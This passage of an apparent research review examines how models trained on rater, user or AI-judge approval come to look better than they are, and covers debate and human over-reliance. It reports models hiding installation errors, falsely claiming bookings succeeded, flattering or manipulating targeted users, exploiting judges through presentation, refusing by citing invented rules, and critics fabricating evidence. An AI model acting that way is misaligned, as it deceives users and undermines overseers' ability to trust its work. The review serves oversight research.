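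They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not actually the best, perfect training on the rater's choices produces at least one of these failures. Compared with the best behaviour, the trained behaviour looks better but is worse, so J_obs − J is larger. By the equation above, E⁺ must then be larger, E⁻ smaller, or both.

The researchers illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the rater reads. If the rater assumes that a silent log probably means the agent skipped the step, hiding a failed installation looks better than showing it, so the agent learns during training to hide errors. A more suspicious rater removes this incentive, but if successful installations are also silent by default, the agent may instead learn to prove that it did the work by producing a long log that the rater would rather not read.

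Reducing underestimation is not a failure in itself. People who hold the harmless view hope for explanations that help a rater recognise a right answer with no loss of accuracy or time. The theorem also does not show how large the failures are. It assumes that the AI reaches the exact optimum and that the rater's beliefs do not adapt to what the AI has learned. If an ideally rational rater knew exactly how the AI behaves, appearance and reality would match on average.

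One possible remedy is to account for what the rater believed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* tested this in four simple simulated cases, using an artificial rater whose beliefs the researchers knew, and the method led to the best behaviour in three. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea with a well-known case in which raters watched video of a robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked to the raters as if it was holding the ball, so they rewarded it. If developers knew what the raters believed, they could credit the approval to grasping instead of to the hand's actual position, but in practice nobody can describe people's beliefs that precisely.

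The problem is likely to matter more for AI agents, which may take many steps to finish a task. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from the observation that evaluators may lack the time or capacity to assess everything an agent did.

### Ratings from users

Developers also train models on ratings from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in a chat window. These ratings cost nothing to collect and reflect what users like. They may also be easier to exploit than those of paid raters, because users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation and a model can adapt to each of them. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general.

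In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The user tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to put the user off with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A real user would eventually discover that there was no booking, but only after their rating had counted towards the model's training.

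In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and some gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while treating everyone else appropriately. An acceptance rate averaged over all users would barely reflect this change, and standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) barely detected it.

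Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. Safety examples made little difference even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though they improved the model's results on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations before each round of training. This stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

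These results show what training can do when ratings are exploitable, but they don't show how often real ratings can be exploited. The users were language models, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour to earn good ratings. They cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people. Micah Carroll, who helped lead this work, later co-wrote the re-examination that questioned the Wen study.

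Training a model for user satisfaction can also make its text more misleading even when it doesn't falsely report success. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of responses with the highest satisfaction rating rose by a reported 48%, to more than 80%, after RLHF. On the Marketplace test, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The increase in vague wording complicates the idea that this training simply removes hedges, since it may remove a useful "I'm not sure" and still add vague phrases that don't help the reader identify which answers are wrong.

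The clearest case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

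OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the likely cause. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although it had found each change beneficial on its own. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. The account is about agreeable behaviour and gives no figures on whether users accepted more wrong answers.

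Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Users' approval had already helped to shape the model, so it was a poor check on whether the model was good enough to release. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It promised to add one, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are favourable.

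## Training against a weaker AI judge

Researchers can easily make an AI judge stronger or weaker, which is harder to do with a group of human raters. They can also collect the judge's verdict on every answer and, in subjects such as mathematics, check whether each verdict is correct. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, training a model on the judge's approval made its answers more accurate at first, then less accurate.

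### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It read the problem and the written solution, but not the true answer or the model's private reasoning, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

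On problems kept out of training, the judge itself got about 67% right. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. In a comparison run, a program rewarded the model for matching the true answer, and accuracy reached 77.3%. At peak accuracy, training on the weaker judge's approval had therefore improved the model more than half as much as training on true answers did.

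As training went on, the model increasingly won the judge's approval through presentation. For example, it stated results authoritatively instead of justifying them, or wrote comments made to look like the judge's own. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge had not changed, so something in the solutions must have led it to check less.

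Accuracy probably rose at first because solving the problem was the easiest way to convince the judge. In a separate run, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, but training for the judge's approval overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to a similar peak.

The later fall may have happened because tricks that exploit the judge's weaknesses carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The model trained on true answers earned much less reward on new problems than on its training problems, but the gap was small for models trained against the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific, but they have not established the cause.

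*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar late collapse in a model trained on its own evaluations. The model's accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts tracked the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

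MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN count the right answers that the judge approves and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong answers that it approves and rejects. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts, 0 for random ones and −1 for verdicts that are always wrong. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four categories. It can therefore reveal a judge that has become too lenient or too harsh.

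The coefficient is closely related to discrimination. If the judge approves a share R of right answers and a share W of wrong ones, the model's accuracy is p, and the judge approves a share a of all answers, the formula becomes

MCC = (R − W) × √[p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a))]

Suppose a model is right 72% of the time, and the judge approves 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The judge then approves 76% of all answers, and the correlation coefficient between approval and correctness is 0.53. If training raises these approval rates to 98% and 80%, overall approval rises to 93%, but the coefficient drops to 0.32.

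The coefficient can be misleading when a model is usually right. A judge with the original rates of 90% and 40% would score only 0.33 on a model with 95% accuracy, although it would be no worse at recognising errors. This effect was negligible in the DeepMind experiment. With the same rates, a rise in accuracy from 67% to 73% lowers the coefficient by about 0.01.

Without a critic, the coefficient declined steadily during training. The judge was therefore probably getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones while the model's accuracy was still improving.

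### Stronger and weaker judges

To see how much the judge's ability mattered, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The model learned to exploit this weakened judge sooner. They argue that the problem is worst when the judge is weaker than the model it judges.

A model can also exploit a judge that is no weaker than itself. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics against judges that were mostly at least as large. Each judge started with a threshold at which it approved 80% of right answers. The table gives the results for the larger Qwen model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size).

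| Size of the Qwen judge | Wrong answers approved | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

Training did less damage when the judge was larger, but even the largest judge came to approve more than half of the wrong answers. Size was a poor predictor across model families, since three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different developers, differed widely in how many more wrong answers they came to approve. Wang suspects that a judge's own ability matters more than the gap between judge and model, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two effects.

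None of these pairings showed a detectable rise in accuracy. Training on true answers improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 5 points, so it could have improved more than it did with these judges. One possible reason the result differs from DeepMind's is that these judges answered yes or no immediately, whereas the DeepMind judge wrote out an assessment first.

Reasoning makes judges harder to exploit, but it can also make the exploitation harder to notice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on those judges' scores. When the judges did not reason, the larger model eventually gave the trained models lower scores, which exposed the problem. When the judges did reason, the larger model gave higher scores, because the trained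 models had learned to deceive it too. One small Llama model learned to refuse requests by citing invented rules and then to declare its refusal appropriate. On a creative-writing test graded by GPT-4.1, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. High scores from a stronger judge are therefore not enough to confirm that training has worked.

### How large the gap can become

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives a limit on the possible damage that favours the harmless view. The gap between a judge's approval rate and a model's accuracy can never exceed the model's error rate:

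approval − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

A judge can overrate a model's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points if the model is right 95% of the time, but by up to 80 points if it is right 20% of the time. In Zhou's main experiment, a Qwen model trained on its own judgements of its answers to school mathematics problems, and it had to answer without reasoning first. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

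The limit applies to the total number of errors that get through, not the share. In a version where the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time before training. After training, the judge's approval rate exceeded the model's accuracy by only 9 points, but the judge approved 54% of the wrong answers. On a set of factual questions that the model got right 89% of the time, the approval rate did not exceed accuracy.

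In the main experiment's run with the most detailed figures, training raised the judge's approval of wrong answers from 65% to 91%, while its approval of right answers stayed at about 96%. Because approval of right answers barely rose, users who behaved like this judge would be worse off after training at nearly any stakes ratio. Gemma, a judge from another developer that was not used in training, showed the same pattern.

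Making the judge work independently helped far more than making it larger. Zhou's judge still approved about 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. This is full verification, but it requires a judge that can solve the problems. The DeepMind judge solved only 67% of its problems, so under this rule it would often have rejected right answers from a better model.

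### What an opponent adds

If the judge cannot do the task itself, another model may be able to point out mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other in short statements, after which a human decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge does not have to find them alone.

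*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on questions about stories that the judge could not read. In a debate, two models argued for different answers. In the comparison condition, a single model, the consultant, argued for one answer, which was right half the time. The researchers made the models more persuasive without training them, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive.

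More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. With strong persuaders, AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after hearing a consultant. Human judges were right 88% and 78% of the time, respectively. Because consultants argued for the right answer half of the time, 54% accuracy means AI judges accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

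The formula that Khan and colleagues used to rate debaters helps to explain the difference. As in chess ratings, the chance of winning depends on the difference between two strengths:

P(judge chooses the right answer) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_right − E_wrong)/400))

Here E_right and E_wrong are the persuasive strengths of the two sides. A lead of 200 points gives the right side a 76% chance of winning. If better rhetoric adds 100 points to both sides, the lead and the judge's accuracy stay the same. A lone consultant has no opponent to cancel the rhetoric, so the same improvement makes the judge more likely to accept whatever the consultant argues for. In the debates, persuasion helped the right side more, which widened its lead.

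The debater defending the right answer may have gained more because it could offer better evidence. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without this tool, a debater could defend a wrong answer by inventing a different story. Their comparison may also make lone explanations look weaker than they are. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a FAR.AI talk, describes the consultant as a stand-in for RLHF. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a model trained with RLHF can choose which answer to defend. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that actually training the debaters also made judges more accurate.

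Comparing two solutions is not enough to gain this benefit. When Kenton and colleagues had their judge pick the better of two solutions, the model exploited the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time. Often both solutions are right or both are wrong, so the judge can choose between them only on presentation. If errors are independent, this happens in about 60% of pairs when the model is right 72% of the time, and in over 90% when it is right 95% of the time. When both solutions are wrong, an opponent can still help by identifying an error they share.

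The DeepMind team also tried to make solutions easier to check by requiring short, numbered steps. With this format, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without it, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics.

### Training with a critic

In the DeepMind version of debate, one model played two roles. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic read it and tried to convince the judge that the answer was wrong. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. Users would see only the solver's first answer, so the critic's job was to improve training.

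With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near that level. This closed about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached with true answers. The coefficient also stayed stable for much longer. The difference between the peaks is small, and the statistical test overstates its certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Avoiding the later fall in accuracy matters more, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when to stop training. Debate used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only about half of each batch to the solver, so slower training may explain some of this stability, though it explains the higher peak less easily.

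The critic helped only when the researchers limited the length of its critiques, to between 50 and 150 words in the main runs. Without a limit, it learned to write long critiques that convinced the judge, and it won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) report in the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy then collapsed. Even with the limit, the critic raised trivial objections as well as real ones. Telling it to be honest made no lasting difference. The AI prosecutor in the trial experiment had also invented evidence despite being told to be honest.

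*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme version of this problem. The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected right answers, though this happened more slowly with a stronger judge. Yet the solver kept becoming more accurate, and with a weak judge it improved more than a solver trained without a critic. Each solution's reward was compared with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so training could still favor right solutions if the judge rejected them slightly less often than wrong ones. The results come from one random seed, and accuracy also rose without a critic. The runs may have been too short to show a later fall in accuracy.

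Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected among Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers instead of training the model. Choosing the answers that a weaker judge rated highest reduced accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs, but raised it by about 20 points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic generally helped, and selecting its most effective critiques made no detectable difference beyond that. In preliminary DeepMind experiments, by contrast, a fixed critic was no better than no critic. Long training can teach a model a trick that it reuses across questions, which selecting answers one question at a time cannot do, so a fixed critic may fail during long training in the same way as a fixed judge. Gould and colleagues also used only a few dozen questions, too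 few to rule out a small benefit from improving the critic.

The judge must also be able to use what the critic tells it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models without training them. Letting the solver defend its answer made judges more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced judges' approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 points compared with the solver's defence alone, and barely changed how often they rejected right ones. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them.

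The same researchers later concluded, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability. The DeepMind results are more encouraging for weak judges. When the solver could answer the critic, accuracy with a weakened judge nearly matched accuracy with the normal judge and a critic alone. Adding a rebuttal did not improve accuracy with the normal judge.

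### Whether truth is easier to defend

Debate relies on the truth having some advantage in an argument. Khan and colleagues found such an advantage when debaters could show genuine quotations. Kenton and colleagues tested for it by using true answers to train a critic on a fixed model's solutions. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

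The model was therefore much better at recognising the truth than at getting the judge to accept it. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them. The result weakens the claim that truth has a natural advantage, at least with this judge. It does not show that falsehood has the advantage, because the test never rewarded the critic for defending false verdicts.

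### How much the early gains count

The early rise is good evidence that training on approval need not make a model less accurate. The model learned a good deal of mathematics from the weaker judge's approval, even though the judge made many mistakes. Rewarding convincing solutions can make them more correct when the judge can catch some errors and the model can find better answers.

The later fall shows that this premise can stop being true during a single training run. Approval rises in both phases, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop and needs other evidence, such as a small set of problems with known answers. Even stopping at the peak would not settle whether the training was harmless, because 27% of the DeepMind model's answers were still wrong at that point and the judge had probably already become less able to recognise them.

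## Whether people check less as models become more accurate

A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, while the share of wrong answers that users catch falls from 60% to 20%. Users then accept 0.8 wrong answers in every 100, down from 4, even though they have become much worse at checking.

### When reduced checking cancels the gain

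If a share e of all answers is wrong, and users catch a share k of the wrong ones, then

uncaught errors = e × (1 − k)

| Accuracy | Errors per 100 answers | Share caught | Uncaught errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 95% | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| 99% | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Users of the 99% model could stop checking entirely and still miss only 1 error per 100 answers. The loss of checking would outweigh a tenfold fall in errors only if users had been catching more than 90% of errors. An accountant comparing figures with receipts might catch that many. Readers who depend on the explanation usually catch far fewer, and in the early ChatGPT fact-checking study they caught only 35% of wrong verdicts.

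If accuracy rises only to 95%, the same decline in checking cancels the gain, leaving users with as many uncaught errors as before. Heavier use can also cancel the gain. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. In the 99% example, people would have to use the model five times as much to cancel the gain, assuming each wrong answer they accept does no more harm than before.

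The gain in these figures comes from accuracy, so they don't show that convincing explanations are harmless. If users of the 99% model still caught 60% of its errors, they would miss 0.4 per 100 answers instead of 0.8. Training that hid the warning signs could therefore double the errors users miss, even though they would still be better off than with the older model.

Users might catch a smaller share of errors because checking is less worthwhile, because they no longer expect errors, or because they have lost practice. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, paying people more might restore their effort but not a skill they have lost.

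### Less reason to make the effort

Suppose a check always finds an error if there is one, and catching an error saves $100. Checking an answer is then worth $10 on average when the model is 90% accurate, but only $1 when it is 99% accurate. A check that takes $3 worth of time makes sense only for the less accurate model. Checking less can therefore be sensible, but it becomes a problem when someone other than the checker bears the cost of errors, as when an employee reviews a model's work for a company. To keep the employee's incentive to check the same as accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the company would have to pay ten times as much for each error caught. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a similar result by Bastani and Cachon, that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate.

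Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, builds a formal model of the choice. A recruiter has to decide whether a job candidate is good. An AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and a number a describes how precise the scores are. At a = 1 the scores carry no information. As a increases, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and bad candidates' towards 0. If half of the candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

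P(good) = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can follow the AI without effort, or spend effort C to find out the truth. A right decision is worth 1, so the effort is worthwhile only if P(good) lies between C and 1 − C.

The recruiter checks every candidate if the AI is useless and doesn't need to check any if it is perfect. Decisions are perfect in both cases, but some errors get through when the AI is between these extremes. Dell'Acqua concludes that a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions. The table shows the model's results for C = 0.1.

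| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates checked | AI's errors caught | Errors left per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 96% | 1.0 |
| 85% | 49% | 89% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 16% | 81% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 3% | 76% | 0.2 |

As the AI becomes more accurate, the recruiter catches a smaller share of its errors, but the number of uncaught errors rises only at first. In this theory, improving an already very accurate model reduces that number. The early rise also depends on the cost of checking. At C = 0.25, the recruiter would miss 6.3 errors per 100 candidates with the 75% accurate AI and 5.5 with the 85% accurate one.

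The recruiter in the model catches most errors while checking few candidates because the score shows which cases are doubtful. Someone reading equally confident explanations for every answer would not know which ones to check.

### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the theory on 181 professional recruiters from an online freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 job applications and chose whom to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

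Each recruiter worked with a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The results below cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI | Seconds per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
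| None | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75% accurate AI than with the 85% accurate one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the weaker AI did not open detectably more sections of the applications. Those with the 85% accurate AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the clearest effect was that recruiters put in more effort when they had the weaker AI.

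The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's conclusion that recruiters did better with the weaker AI depends on a second measure, a ten-point scale that also included their confidence. The difference on that scale was about 0.2 points (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the recruiters would have done better to pay no attention and follow the AI. It was right 85% of the time, while their decisions were right 74% of the time. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the accuracy figure. The better AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". This wording might have affected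 the recruiters. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

The experiment also departs from the theory, in which effort reveals the truth. Nobody can establish how good a person is at mathematics by rereading a short job application, so ten more seconds could add little. The result might be different for a task in which people can look up the answer.

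People seem to respond to how often an AI fails, but not very strongly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people a diagram-drawing tool that failed at one, three or five of ten tasks. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If they had expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, that chance would have been worth 45 cents with one failure in ten and 25 cents with five. The study did not measure whether people caught errors, but the small change in bids suggests that checking may change less than the theory predicts.

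### Measuring effort and the use of advice separately

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues separates reduced effort from giving the AI's advice too little weight. A person who spends less time on a question may still get it right, and one who works hard may still underweight the advice. The economists recorded how long people took over each statement, whether they clicked a link to a Google search, and whether they said they had used an outside source. People took about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it gave a 50% probability.

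The economists' main measure is V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, x, of the probability that the statement is true. Someone who always follows the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Whenever the AI was fairly sure, people did worse than that. In a second round of the experiment, for example, people who saw an estimate of 81% were right about 78% of the time.

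To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers of people who saw no AI estimate to work out how good people's own information was at each level of effort. They could then infer how much information people lost by making less effort when they saw an estimate, and how well people combined the information they still had with the AI's advice.

Seeing the AI's estimates cut the average time people spent per statement from 48 seconds to about 44. If they had relied on their own information alone, this reduced effort would have lowered their accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The loss was larger, at 2.7 points, for statements the AI rated as probably false.

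Poor weighing of the advice reduced accuracy more. If people had made perfect use of their own information and the AI's, their accuracy would have been 2.2 points higher. Correcting their overconfidence in their own information would have added 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have added only 0.1.

### Errors that people no longer expect

Someone can look at every answer and still overlook the few that are wrong. Researchers studied this problem in other automation long before chatbots. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people missed more of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described overreliance on automation as a form of misuse. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, overreliance leads people to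 follow wrong recommendations and to fail to act when the automation gives no warning.

Wolfe and colleagues showed in the 2000s that people searching images miss more targets when few images contain one. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work that found this prevalence effect among trained staff in simulated airport screening and in real breast-cancer screening. Researchers attribute the effect to a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target.

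*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms. Taking the majority verdict of seven people did not help at 10%, because each person was slightly more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to find it. A majority vote among people reviewing an AI's answers could miss rare errors for the same reason.

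The researchers also tested a remedy on a medical image-labelling platform, where 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. Workers also received feedback on practice cells with known answers. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice cells were cancerous than when 20% were. An employer could similarly mix known errors into the answers that staff review.

People do not always do worse on rare cases, however. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into two kinds. When one kind was much more common, participants were less accurate on that kind. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and changed some right answers. People who review a very accurate model's answers might likewise reject correct ones because they feel some must be wrong.

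Experiments with medical advice show that people can miss many errors once they trust an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and 45.5% when they were wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures measure the harm from wrong suggestions, but not how much the initial run of correct ones contributed to it.

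Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, varied an AI's accuracy directly. Forty-eight physicians, including final-year medical students, classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten cases, where every recommendation was wrong, the physicians overrode 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

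Half of the physicians had to make their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. This did not help, and in the final ten cases they got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. When the AI was right 60% of the time or less, the physicians were less accurate with it than without it. That fits older findings, summarised in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, that an aid can be worse than none when it is less than about 70 to 75% reliable.

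For the earlier cases, the accuracy figures combine right and wrong recommendations, so they do not show whether the physicians caught a smaller share of errors when errors were rarer. Any difference would also be hard to interpret, because the AI always got worse in the same order, and in the last ten cases the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports another experiment, in which people's trust in an automated aid did not follow changes in its reliability, even though they received immediate feedback on their results.

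### Losing practice

People who get their answers from a model may also have fewer chances to learn to judge claims themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged four headlines with pictures, half of which were AI-generated fakes. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right verdict, before judging new items alone.

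The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points and persuaded people to give up a mistaken verdict in 81% of the conversations where they had started with one. But the improvement did not carry over to new items that people judged alone straight after the conversations. Their accuracy on these was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in the first session, almost entirely because they mistook more fakes for real items.

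This is better evidence that people gained no skill than that they lost skill. Participants' accuracy before using the AI was 6.8 percentage points lower in the week 4 session than in the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The larger fall after the conversations may reflect tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the AI. The study also had no comparison group that went without AI for the four weeks.

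The researchers had removed the items that the AI got wrong, so participants had no practice at noticing its mistakes. Users of a highly accurate model also get little practice. In an exploratory analysis, people whose conversations included guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own, and those who got the answer at the start tended to be worse. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the most persuasive explanation may not teach readers the most.

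### Following the model or overruling it

A person who catches errors may also reject right answers. By the earlier formula for choices between two answers, overruling the model improves accuracy only if

(1 − p) × k > p × f

where p is the model's accuracy, k is the share of wrong answers that the person overrules, and f is the share of right ones. At 90% accuracy, a person who catches 60% of the errors helps as long as f is below 6.7%. At 99% accuracy, a person who catches 20% of them must wrongly overrule no more than about 1 right answer in 500.

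Few people are precise enough to improve on a very accurate model by overruling it whenever they disagree. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, overruling the AI at every disagreement would do more harm than good once the AI was more than about 81% accurate. The experts also often left their own ratings unchanged after noticing a problem, so they would not have corrected every error they caught.

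Several other results support Collins's argument. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment were right only 81% of the time, although the AI was right 90% of the time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled even the perfect AI often enough to get 15% of decisions wrong. Experience did not prevent this, as the perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 points among recruiters who reported considerable hiring experience and by 17 points among the rest.

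The estimates by Agarwal and colleagues for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest the same. With web access, the model judged 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. If people saw its estimates and made every decision, their accuracy would be about 83.0%. If they decided only the 14% of statements on which the model was unsure, overall accuracy would be 86.7%. These figures assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

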